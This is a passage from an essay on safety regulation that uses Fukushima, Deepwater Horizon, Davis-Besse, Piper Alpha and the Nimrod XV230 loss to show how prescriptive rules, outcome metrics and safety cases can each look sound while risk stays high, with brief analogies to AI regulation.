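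TEPCO recalculated the tsunami height several times. In 2002, a new method from Japan's civil engineering society gave 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some pump equipment but did not change the licensing documents. In 2008, its engineers assumed that a great earthquake could happen off Fukushima, as one had further north along the same trench, and got up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for more study of this result. A 2009 update without that assumption gave about 6.1 metres.

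The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres at the main part of the site, where the ground was 10 metres above the reference level. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear body), the agency's then head, Yukiya Amano, called it the worst accident at a nuclear plant since Chernobyl. The ground motion, by contrast, was nearly equal to what the design allowed for, according to TEPCO.

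An IAEA mission to Japan shortly after the accident concluded that the site evaluation and design had considered tsunamis, but that the plant had insufficient layers of defence against them. According to a news report reposted by ICSF, a fishworkers' organisation, the agency later found that TEPCO took no interim protective measures in response to the higher estimates, and that Japan's regulator did not require it to act promptly. By contrast, operators of the American plants with doubtful fire barriers sent out patrols as an interim measure.

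TEPCO's 1966 estimate of tsunami height was an honest one based on poor data. By 2008 the company had calculated a height five times as great, using a disputed assumption, and the plant still complied with its licence. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. Because the limit was fixed, the plant could remain compliant while they postponed a decision. AI laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training computation could go out of date in the same way, as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation.

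### Aircraft under older rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has amended its code for large airliners more than 140 times since 1965, far more often than Japan revised the tsunami height. But an amendment does not automatically apply to aircraft whose design the agency has already approved. Under a practice called "grandfathering", an existing design, or a new version of it, can keep to the older requirements.

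An entirely new airliner must meet the code in force when its manufacturer applies for a certificate. A manufacturer can also modify an approved aircraft and apply to amend its certificate. Under a rule the FAA adopted in 2000, the modified version should in principle meet the current code too. But the manufacturer can keep to earlier requirements if the change is not "significant", for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer requirement would add little to safety or be impractical. A modified aircraft can therefore have parts that meet requirements from several decades.

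In 1988, for example, the FAA began to require seats in newly designed airliners to protect passengers in a crash test at 16 times the force of gravity. The old standard was a steady load of 9 times the force of gravity, and manufacturers could still build older designs with seats that met only that standard. A later rule closed this gap for US airlines, but only for aircraft built from October 2009. By then, manufacturers and airlines had already chosen to fit stronger seats in many aircraft.

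Grandfathering gives a manufacturer a reason to keep modifying an old design even when a new one might be safer, because doing so avoids the cost of showing that every part meets the current code. Airlines like these derivative aircraft too, because pilots need less retraining. Boeing's 737 MAX, approved in 2017, was derived from a 1960s aircraft. The manufacturer also has an incentive to describe a change as minor, much as the operator in the fuel-line example ran its pipe at 198 °C. Engineers may leave an old system alone because improving it makes it an affected area, which may have to meet the whole of the current requirement. That could cost far more than the improvement.

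Still, there are good reasons for the practice. A design that has flown tens of millions of times has already shown many of its faults, unlike a new one. If every modification had to meet the latest code in full, manufacturers might make fewer of them, including ones that improve safety. The strength of this defence depends on how much of the old experience still applies. That experience is good evidence about an unchanged wing, but weak evidence about a new flight-control function or how crews will react to it.

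The NRC did the opposite with its fire rule, which set requirements for plants already operating before 1979. This avoided grandfathering, but plants built without enough separation between their cables then needed something they could retrofit, and Thermo-Lag was easy to install.

### More rules, written faster

Supporters of prescriptive rules usually respond to such cases by asking regulators to write more rules and write them faster. This would certainly have helped in some cases. The NRC's fire rule came five years after Browns Ferry. The US offshore regulator published a major rule on well control in April 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Regulators often adopt technical standards written by industry bodies, which revise them regularly. But the National Academies note that a US agency ordinarily has to amend its regulation before it can require the newer version.

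Faster rule-making would have done little about Hemyc, because the rule had been in force since 1980. The delay was in finding out whether the barrier met the rule, and then in acting on the answer. The staff responsible had other priorities. In 1993 the NRC's chairman told Congress that a staff report had partly attributed a delay of at least three to five years over Thermo-Lag to a general view that fire protection was rarely a serious safety concern. At Fukushima, too, the higher estimate existed three years before the wave, but there was no decision to act on it. A regulator that hesitates to enforce a new estimate would probably also hesitate to write it into a rule.

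Prescriptive rules are attractive because they take little effort to check, but adding more of them also erodes that advantage. If one new item added ten minutes to each of the US offshore regulator's 20,000 yearly inspections, it would take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time inspectors. Fifty such items would need about 100 more inspectors, when the agency had 125. Without them, inspectors would have to spend less time on each item or make fewer visits. The operator's engineers must also spread their time over more items, as the Kemeny commission complained. In aviation, every new requirement also widens the gap between the current code and the older one, which makes a derivative design more attractive.

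How much an extra rule helps depends on why the unlisted installations are dangerous. If all 8 in the invented example have the same vibrating fuel line, one more checklist item could catch nearly all of them. If each is dangerous for its own reason, the regulator needs eight rules and won't know what to write in all of them until seven or eight installations have caused trouble. Offshore disasters are closer to the second case, given the site-specific risks that the National Academies describe. Deeper water and more complex equipment also keep changing the conditions.

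### Hazards that suit a detailed rule

Many hazards recur in much the same form, and it is hard to improve on a detailed rule for these. The National Academies give the example of corrosion on the outside of steel pipelines. Engineers understand it well, and they can prevent it under a wide range of conditions with cathodic protection, a low-voltage current applied to the pipe. US and Canadian regulators require cathodic protection. If operators instead had to write an argument about corrosion, they would have more opportunity to avoid the cost, and the regulator would need an expert to assess the argument. For strikes by excavators, the US regulator requires every pipeline operator to take part in a "call-before-you-dig" system and also asks for a custom damage-prevention programme to cover local differences.

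The US pipeline regulator first let operators adapt their integrity management programmes to their own circumstances, but it has since added more prescriptive requirements because the original ones were ambiguous and some operators performed poorly. British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept their management rules general because they fear that too much instruction would weaken operators' sense of responsibility, but they also keep specific rules for common risks.

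Understanding the hazard is not enough, however. Fire was a familiar danger in 1980, and it was sensible to require an hour's protection for the cables. But the NRC could check only the wrapping and a report, not the protection itself. An inspector can measure the voltage on a protected pipeline at any time, whereas a fire barrier has to be burned to prove that it works. When protection can't be tested without destroying it, the rule needs a further requirement, such as independent tests on samples taken from the plants' own stock and installed by their usual staff. Texas Utilities' 1992 tests came close to this, and within 41 minutes they exposed a weakness that years of paperwork had not revealed.

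## How outcome metrics look good while risk stays high

A regulator that uses an outcome metric counts what goes wrong and can leave the equipment to the operator, so it does not have to know whether a fire barrier works. This is reasonable for road deaths, which are common enough that a few years of figures can identify a dangerous road. But major accidents at nuclear plants and on oil rigs are so rare that almost every operator, safe or dangerous, has a clean record.

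### What a clean record proves

Suppose ten plants each run for ten years with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident per year. The chance of no major accident over those 100 plant-years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. If the yearly risk is only 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 99 per cent. A clean record is likely either way, so it barely distinguishes between plants whose risks differ tenfold.

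If a regulator initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely, then after ten years without an accident it would still put the chance of the higher one at about 48 per cent. An accident would be much stronger evidence, raising that figure to about 90 per cent, but the regulator exists to prevent accidents.

The same arithmetic shows how long a failure-free record must be to be convincing. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, its chance of surviving *n* hours is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would last that long less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works with years.

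The ten plants' 100 plant-years without an accident support only the claim that the yearly risk per plant is below about 1 in 33. Showing a risk below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 accident-free plant-years, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. The 103 commercial reactors in the United States in 2006 would together have needed about 29 years without an accident to support the first figure and about 290 years to support the second. Over that time the plants would have aged and changed, so the early years would be poor evidence about the current risk.

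An operator can exploit outcome metrics without hiding anything. If it cancels maintenance and its yearly risk of an accident rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it saves the money at once and still has a 99 per cent chance of going another ten years without one.

### One failure per billion flight hours

Aviation has a far more demanding target. Airworthiness codes require catastrophic system failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one per billion flight hours for each kind of failure. They based this figure on a rough calculation. Airliners of the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner might have 100 different failures capable of destroying it, and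 allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a given failure to demonstrate a rate of one per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them, but the regulator has to decide whether to approve the aircraft before it carries passengers.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target for the computers that control aircraft. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, testing a single copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a confident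 estimate.

Testing still takes too long if engineers fix faults as they find them. They can plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the line, but Butler and Finelli calculated that one program from an earlier experiment would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing is more practical for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 16 months. A flight-control computer doesn't have this advantage because it handles ten or more inputs every second.

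Manufacturers therefore meet the target by calculation. They measure the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure, and multiply them. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written programs that vote on each output. The system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each program is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a joint error is about 3 in a trillion per run, or roughly 1 in 100 million per hour at one run a second. If the errors are related, the hourly failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100, a million times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

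For physical faults, it is often sensible to assume independence. Engineers can put redundant computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies, and a worn part in one box won't wear out a part in another. But design errors come from human reasoning, and two programmers may misread the same difficult requirement. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

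A long trial may not expose the mistake either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million. A team that tested for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, even though its calculated risk was a thousand times too low.

Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the international standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for safety software, acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Butler and Finelli saw two options, setting a target modest enough to test or giving up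 on measurement, and disliked both.

Aviation authorities have largely given up on measuring the safety of software. They ask for more rigorous development and checking where a fault would be more dangerous, but not for a failure probability. They do ask for one for hardware, but the manufacturer supports it with an argument much like a small safety case. A manufacturer that wrongly treats two systems as independent can make the calculated probability far lower without changing the aircraft. One protection is that the regulations also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that fault to be.

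### Injury rates and the Deepwater Horizon

Firms and regulators that cannot count disasters often count injuries to individual workers. A company whose staff work 10 million hours a year, with one injury per 200,000 hours, will record about 50 injuries. If it halves the rate, the improvement will be obvious within a year. Injury rates are easy to collect and change quickly, which is also part of the appeal of benchmark scores for AI models. But most injuries come from falls, dropped objects and hand tools, while most major accidents come from escaping fuel or pressure.

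The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean owned and ran for the oil company BP. On 20 April 2010 its crew was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, with managers from both companies on board. No one on the rig had missed a day's work because of an injury in seven years. According to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012), BP and Transocean officials were praising workers that day for their low injury rate. That evening, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The resulting oil spill was the largest in the history of offshore drilling.

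Before leaving the well, the crew had to find out whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. They replaced some of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure would have stayed down. Instead it rose in the drill pipe, while the kill line, a second pipe into the well, seemed to show none. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) traces the mismatch to a thick fluid that the crew had pumped between the mud and the seawater, which ended up in the wrong place and probably plugged the kill line. The board saw evidence of confirmation bias in how people interpreted the readings. They accepted the reassuring one and went on removing mud.

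No US rule required this test or set a criterion for passing it. The injury rate didn't make up for this, because failed cement or a misread pressure gauge adds nothing to the injury count until someone is hurt.

The metrics also affected pay. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened. Individual BP staff had performance plans with no measures of process safety, which is the control of major hazards such as fuel and pressure. Before the blowout, Transocean had recognised that it needed such measures, but its bonuses still gave too little weight to preventing major accidents.

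The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people in April 2010, nine of whom worked for Transocean. In its statement to shareholders the next year, the company still described 2010 as its best year ever for safety, and its executives received part of their safety bonus. An injury rate that counts each death as one case, the same as a treated cut, hardly changes when nine people die in a large company. After public criticism, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

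On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery returned to their trailers from a lunch held to celebrate their excellent injury record. Soon afterwards, an explosion during the start-up of a process unit killed 15 people and injured 180. Cheryl MacKenzie, an investigator for the US Chemical Safety Board, told a hearing in 2012 that the Texas City and Macondo disasters bore an "eerie resemblance". The board had recommended wider use of process safety indicators in 2007. BP built a stronger risk management system after Texas City but did not apply it effectively at Macondo.

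US offshore regulators had also judged safety largely by injury and death figures, according to Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012). They have since changed the rules, but the board's 2016 draft report still described a culture of minimal compliance in the Gulf (ISHN, 2016).

The companies did not fully accept this account. In the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), BP pointed to substantial changes since the accident. Transocean, which had refused to cooperate with the investigation, said it was gratified that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety. Transocean had a point, since the commitment was real and the injury record was probably accurate.

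A low injury rate was evidently compatible with a very high risk of an explosion, so it should not be used as a pass mark for major hazards. It may also have drawn managers' attention away from the well, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Injury rates and disaster risk could still be related across an industry, since a firm that is careless about handrails may also be careless about cement, and two disasters are not enough to rule this out.

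### Counting precursor events

A precursor event is a leak, near miss or component failure that could have led to a major accident. Precursors arise from the same hazards as disasters but are much more frequent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested counting oil and gas releases, overdue safety repairs and "kicks" (unplanned flows of fluid into a well), and measuring how quickly crews respond to kicks.

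Counting serious leaks can give much more information about risk than counting accidents alone. Suppose that one serious leak in 50 leads to a major accident. The ten plants with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 1,000 would then average about 5 serious leaks in ten years, while ten plants with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would average about 0.5. The chance of recording no leaks over the decade would be less than 1 per cent for the riskier group and about 60 per cent for the safer group. The chances of recording no accidents were 90 and 99 per cent.

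The comparison assumes that one leak in 50 becomes a disaster at every plant. If a plant halves its leaks but lets its gas detectors deteriorate, so that one leak in 10 becomes a disaster, its risk rises by a factor of 2.5 even though its leak count improves. A regulator therefore needs to know the condition of the remaining defences as well as the number of leaks.

Reports of precursors also have to reach someone who will act on them. In December 2009, four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful pressure test. The barrier then failed, and oil and gas entered the well before the crew regained control. Transocean had learned what could go wrong at this stage of the work, but the lesson did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

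### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had one of the most serious near misses in American nuclear power. In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid over several years, and its boric acid had eaten through six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch (8 mm) thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the back-up systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

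Since April 2000 the NRC had rated plants by colour, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. The ratings combined inspectors' findings with numerical performance indicators that the plants reported themselves, such as unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures and cooling water leakage. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the cavity. A speaker at a US House of Representatives hearing later called the green findings "entirely wrong".

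The leakage figures were correct but could mislead. The NRC allowed a plant to lose up to 1 gallon (3.8 litres) of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources, a limit set in 1973 based on what the technology of that time could detect.

| Leakage at Davis-Besse | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| NRC limit for unidentified leakage | 1 |
| Normal level, 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.06 or less |
| Peak after mid-1998, mostly from a faulty relief valve | 0.8 |
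| After the valve's repair in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Later estimate for the tube beside the cavity | 0.025 |

The leak that destroyed the lid was a fortieth of the limit, so the plant would have passed even with an excellent instrument. It had none, so its staff estimated leakage by comparing the water they expected in the system with the water they could account for. The result varied so much from day to day that it was sometimes negative. A separate rule banned any leak through the reactor vessel itself, but nobody could enforce it without knowing where the water came from.

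The change in the leakage rate was more useful evidence. After the repair, the rate remained more than double its old level. The NRC knew this but did not pursue it, because the difference between 0.06 and 0.2 seemed unimportant when the limit was 1 gallon.

Other signs did not count towards any indicator. Staff had seldom needed to clean boric acid from the building's air coolers before 1998, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, made the cleaning routine. Filters on the radiation monitors, which usually lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, sometimes with rust. NRC inspectors mentioned some of these signs in their 1999 reports. Under the new rating system, they could report only issues of more than minor significance. The leak was below its limit, so the signs disappeared from the reports.

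The good rating also made discovery less likely. The NRC sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions at plants it regarded as good performers, and regional staff were busy with plants that had worse records. France, by contrast, required operators to remove the insulation and examine the tubes at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the lids most prone to cracking before any cracks appeared. Neither of these means-based measures depended on noticing a small leak.

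In autumn 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the NRC considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection, but agreed to wait until February 2002, partly on the basis of a risk estimate. It put the yearly chance that a tube would break and cause a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50, and the chance that this would damage the core at 1 in 370, so the yearly chance of core damage from a broken tube was 1 in 18,500. GAO's consultants criticised the NRC for not analysing the uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. Even so, the estimated risk was higher than the agency normally accepted. The calculation covered cracked tubes but not the cavity, which the NRC did not yet know about.

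The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the agency must rely on plants for complete and accurate information. That reliance is the main weakness of operator-reported metrics. FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that workers had cleaned the lid in 2000, but they had not finished the job. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the acid crystals were so thick in 1998 that staff couldn't see the metal. In 2006 FirstEnergy paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001.

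The false statements concerned the inspections that FirstEnergy used to argue for a delay. But the leakage indicator could stay green without falsification because its pass mark was too loose for the hazard.

### Under-reporting

A plant that reports its own indicators has a reason to keep them green, because a white one brings extra inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) counted more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005. Of these, 156 were outside the green range, none of them yellow or red, and 46 of the 103 plants never had an indicator outside green. Over the same years, NRC inspectors issued 7 yellow findings and 5 red ones, including a red one for Davis-Besse.

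Under-reporting may explain these figures, although inspectors checked the reported data every year. The plants may also have performed well on what the indicators measure, or the thresholds may have been generous because the NRC had agreed them with the industry. Still, an indicator that is green more than 99 per cent of the time is of little use for ranking plants, and inspections, rather than the indicators, revealed the serious problems.

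In a hypothetical example, one oil platform has 12 leaks in a year and reports all of them, while another has 20 and reports 8. If the regulator fines any platform that reports more than 10, it will fine the safer and more honest operator. The next year, that operator's staff may classify some small leaks as "seeps", which don't count. Both platforms would then pass, and the regulator could no longer tell from the count how often either one leaks.

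Injury and leak figures can be too low even when nobody has ordered staff to conceal anything. A crew that will lose its bonus over one injury may persuade a colleague to treat a sprained wrist at home. A supervisor who has to estimate the size of a leak after closing the valve will be tempted to choose a figure at the lower end of the range. An operator that starts to take reporting seriously will also look more dangerous, because its reported incidents rise before its risk falls.

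A regulator that wants to attach penalties to a number should prefer events that outsiders can see. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the electricity grid loses its output and other people notice, whereas only the crew may know about a well kick that it controlled within minutes. But penalties can also affect whether a visible event happens. If unplanned shutdowns count against a plant, the staff have a reason to keep a doubtful reactor running until they are sure something is wrong.

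### Norway's risk-level survey

Norway's offshore regulator collects data on accident precursors but does not use it as a pass mark. Since about 2000 it has published a yearly survey of the risk level in Norway's oil and gas industry. Companies, unions and the authorities had disagreed about whether offshore safety was getting worse, and they needed figures that all would accept.

Companies report leaks of oil or gas above 0.1 kilograms a second, well-control incidents, ships on a collision course with a platform, and damage to structures. The regulator's analysts weight the events by how many people they could have killed and adjust for the amount of offshore activity. They also collect test results for safety equipment, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves. Offshore workers answer a questionnaire about safety and working conditions every second year.

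This covers both parts of the risk in the leak example, since the analysts have the number of leaks and some evidence of how well the remaining defences work. Workers' answers could also expose a company that under-reported its leaks. Oil companies can use the same approach internally. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described how Statoil, the Norwegian state-controlled company now called Equinor, tracked the condition of individual safety barriers on its installations.

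The regulator uses the survey results to see which hazards are growing across the industry and to decide what to ask about in its audits. Poor results do not put a platform in breach of the law. The National Academies had doubts about enforceable limits but recommended a similar use of precursor data. They thought regulators could work with the industry to track near misses, monitor the effects of their own rules and help operators assess their risk programmes.

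Reported leaks fell from roughly 40 a year around 2000 to about 10 in 2007, then rose to about 15 over the next few years. The industry's trade association had set a target for reducing leaks, but there was no legal penalty for missing it. Some of the fall may reflect lower estimates of leaks near the 0.1-kilogram threshold. But companies then reported an increase, which operators intent on keeping the count low would have tried to avoid.

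Even good precursor data can miss the installation that is in trouble. In May 2010, when leaks were still far below their earlier level, Statoil temporarily lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform. The Norwegian regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident. It reached that conclusion by investigating the well and how Statoil had planned the work, and could not have reached it from an industry-wide total.

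## How safety cases persuade while risk stays high

The Norwegian regulator learned how close Gullfaks C had come to disaster by examining how Statoil planned the well. With a safety case, the regulator examines the plan before work starts. The operator has to explain why its plan is safe enough, and the regulator can refuse it. This can deal with hazards that rules don't mention and leak counts don't reveal. But the regulator is accepting an argument, and bad arguments sometimes persuade people. Britain's nuclear industry wrote early forms of safety case in the 1950s, and the idea spread to offshore oil after that industry's deadliest accident.

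### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988 a maintenance crew removed the safety valve from one of two pumps and closed the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first. The light fuel it handled escaped past the plate and exploded. The platform's fire walls could not withstand a blast, and the fire then burst pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, told an oil industry conference that RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft had circled overhead to help coordinate the rescue.

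The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to investigate. The platform had a permit-to-work system that should have told the night shift about unfinished maintenance, but the staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier and found nothing seriously wrong. Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. In his 1990 report he recommended that each operator be required to show, in a safety case, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards of its installation. He also recommended moving offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

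Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for HSE from 1991 to 2001, explained this choice in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argued that rule-making could not have kept up with changes in technology and would have held back innovation, including in safety. Platforms also differ, even when they look alike. He contrasted them with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which come in a few classes and have a single operator, so detailed rules can fit all of them. In the invented example of 100 installations, Cullen was trying to reach the ones with dangers specific to them. He wanted detailed rules to continue alongside the safety cases, and they did.

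### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, what people will use it for and where. The objective states what counts as safe enough. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports each step of that argument. According to Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, good practice is to build the argument hazard by hazard. For each hazard, the people writing the case state what would count as dealing with it adequately, then cite evidence that they have done so.

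Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The fuel line near a hot pipe gives a small example, again with invented figures:

- Scope: one model of machine, in ordinary service, for the next five years.
- Objective: for each machine, a yearly chance of fire at the hot pipe below 1 in 10,000.
- Argument: a fire needs both a fuel leak and a gap in the pipe's insulation.
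  - Claim 1: a joint near the pipe leaks about once in 100 years of running.
    - Evidence: maintenance records for 40 machines over 10 years, with 4 leaks.
  - Claim 2: about 1 machine in 200 has a gap in its insulation.
    - Evidence: engineers inspected 400 machines and found 2 gaps.
  - Stated assumption: leaks are no more common on machines with gaps.
    - Evidence: an engineer's study of what causes each fault.
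- Conclusion: the yearly chance of a fire is 1/100 × 1/200, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the permitted risk.

A reviewer who checks this tree line by line will find nothing wrong, because the records are accurate, the arithmetic is right, and its authors have stated and examined an assumption. But they also assumed, without writing it down, that fuel can reach the pipe only through a leaking joint. That was true when they collected the evidence, but crews have since started refilling the tank while the machine is running, and each machine's tank overflows onto the pipe about once every two years. The yearly chance of a fire from this route alone is 1/2 × 1/200, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times the objective.

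Nothing in the tree points to the overflow, so better evidence for the two claims would not expose it. A reviewer could find it by asking how else fuel might reach the pipe, or by talking to the people who refill the machine. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes implicit assumptions as common in existing safety cases, which makes it hard to tell which parts of an argument a change in the plant has undermined. If the people who wrote the safety case knew about the overflow and left it out, they were gaming the requirement. If nobody had told them, the case is paper safety produced in good faith, but the machine is just as dangerous.

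### Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a Nimrod MR2, an RAF patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and entered service in 1969. Engineers created its fatal weakness in three steps. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct to carry very hot air from the engines. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning pack to the duct in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Fuel could then reach pipes at about 400 degrees in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

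On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had fire and smoke warnings. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the pilot of a Harrier jet saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that had overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the hot duct.

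The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry. The aircraft had a recent safety case, because regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

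BAE's engineers had listed the danger from the hot duct as Hazard H73 but had not assessed it properly. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

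Neither the project team nor QinetiQ found this out. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk to nuclear engineers, describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

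The reports contained the words "Open" and "Unclassified", so any reviewer who read them at this stage could have asked why, without having to discover a hidden assumption. That makes Nimrod a different kind of failure from the claim tree above, and in a way a worse one. The ministry's own terms for signing a document may not have helped. Under UK government guidance on safety case reports, a person who "agrees" a report confirms that it gives a fair picture only as far as they know, so even someone who knows very little can agree it.

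The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind would support only the claim that the whole fleet's yearly chance of one was below about 1 in 10. There had also been warnings. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227.

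The Ministry of Defence flew the aircraft, commissioned the safety case, set the rules the case had to meet and accepted it. Its logistics organisation also had a target of cutting output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review. Over the same years the ministry abolished or downgraded several of its safety checks, including the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. The leader of the project team told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him. When an internal review raised concerns in 1998 about overstretch in the Nimrod force, officials dismissed them as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

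Nimrod is therefore strong evidence about safety cases that an organisation approves for itself, and weaker evidence about offshore cases, which go to a regulator that doesn't own the platforms. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case written with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, so he did not blame the form itself. He was judging in hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because H73 was already on the list.

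BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for its failings and apologised (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). The government created a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, as the defence secretary told MPs in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

### How a weak point stays hidden

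Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and he recommended a list of seven "traps" by Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York. The two lists overlap a good deal, and their faults fall into five groups according to how each helps a bad case get accepted.

| How the case gets through | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps |
|---|---|---|
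| The authors start from the conclusion | Self-fulfilling prophecies; written for compliance only | The "apologetic" case; the approximation to the truth |
| Bulk or polish hides the weak point | Excessive length; obscure language; minor and major hazards treated alike; cost out of proportion to the risk | The illusion of pictures; routine "prescriptive" cases |
| The authors do not know the machine in use | Routine outsourcing; too little input from operators and maintainers | |
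| The case describes an earlier machine | "Archaeology" in old design papers; ignoring age; not a living document | The case left on a shelf |
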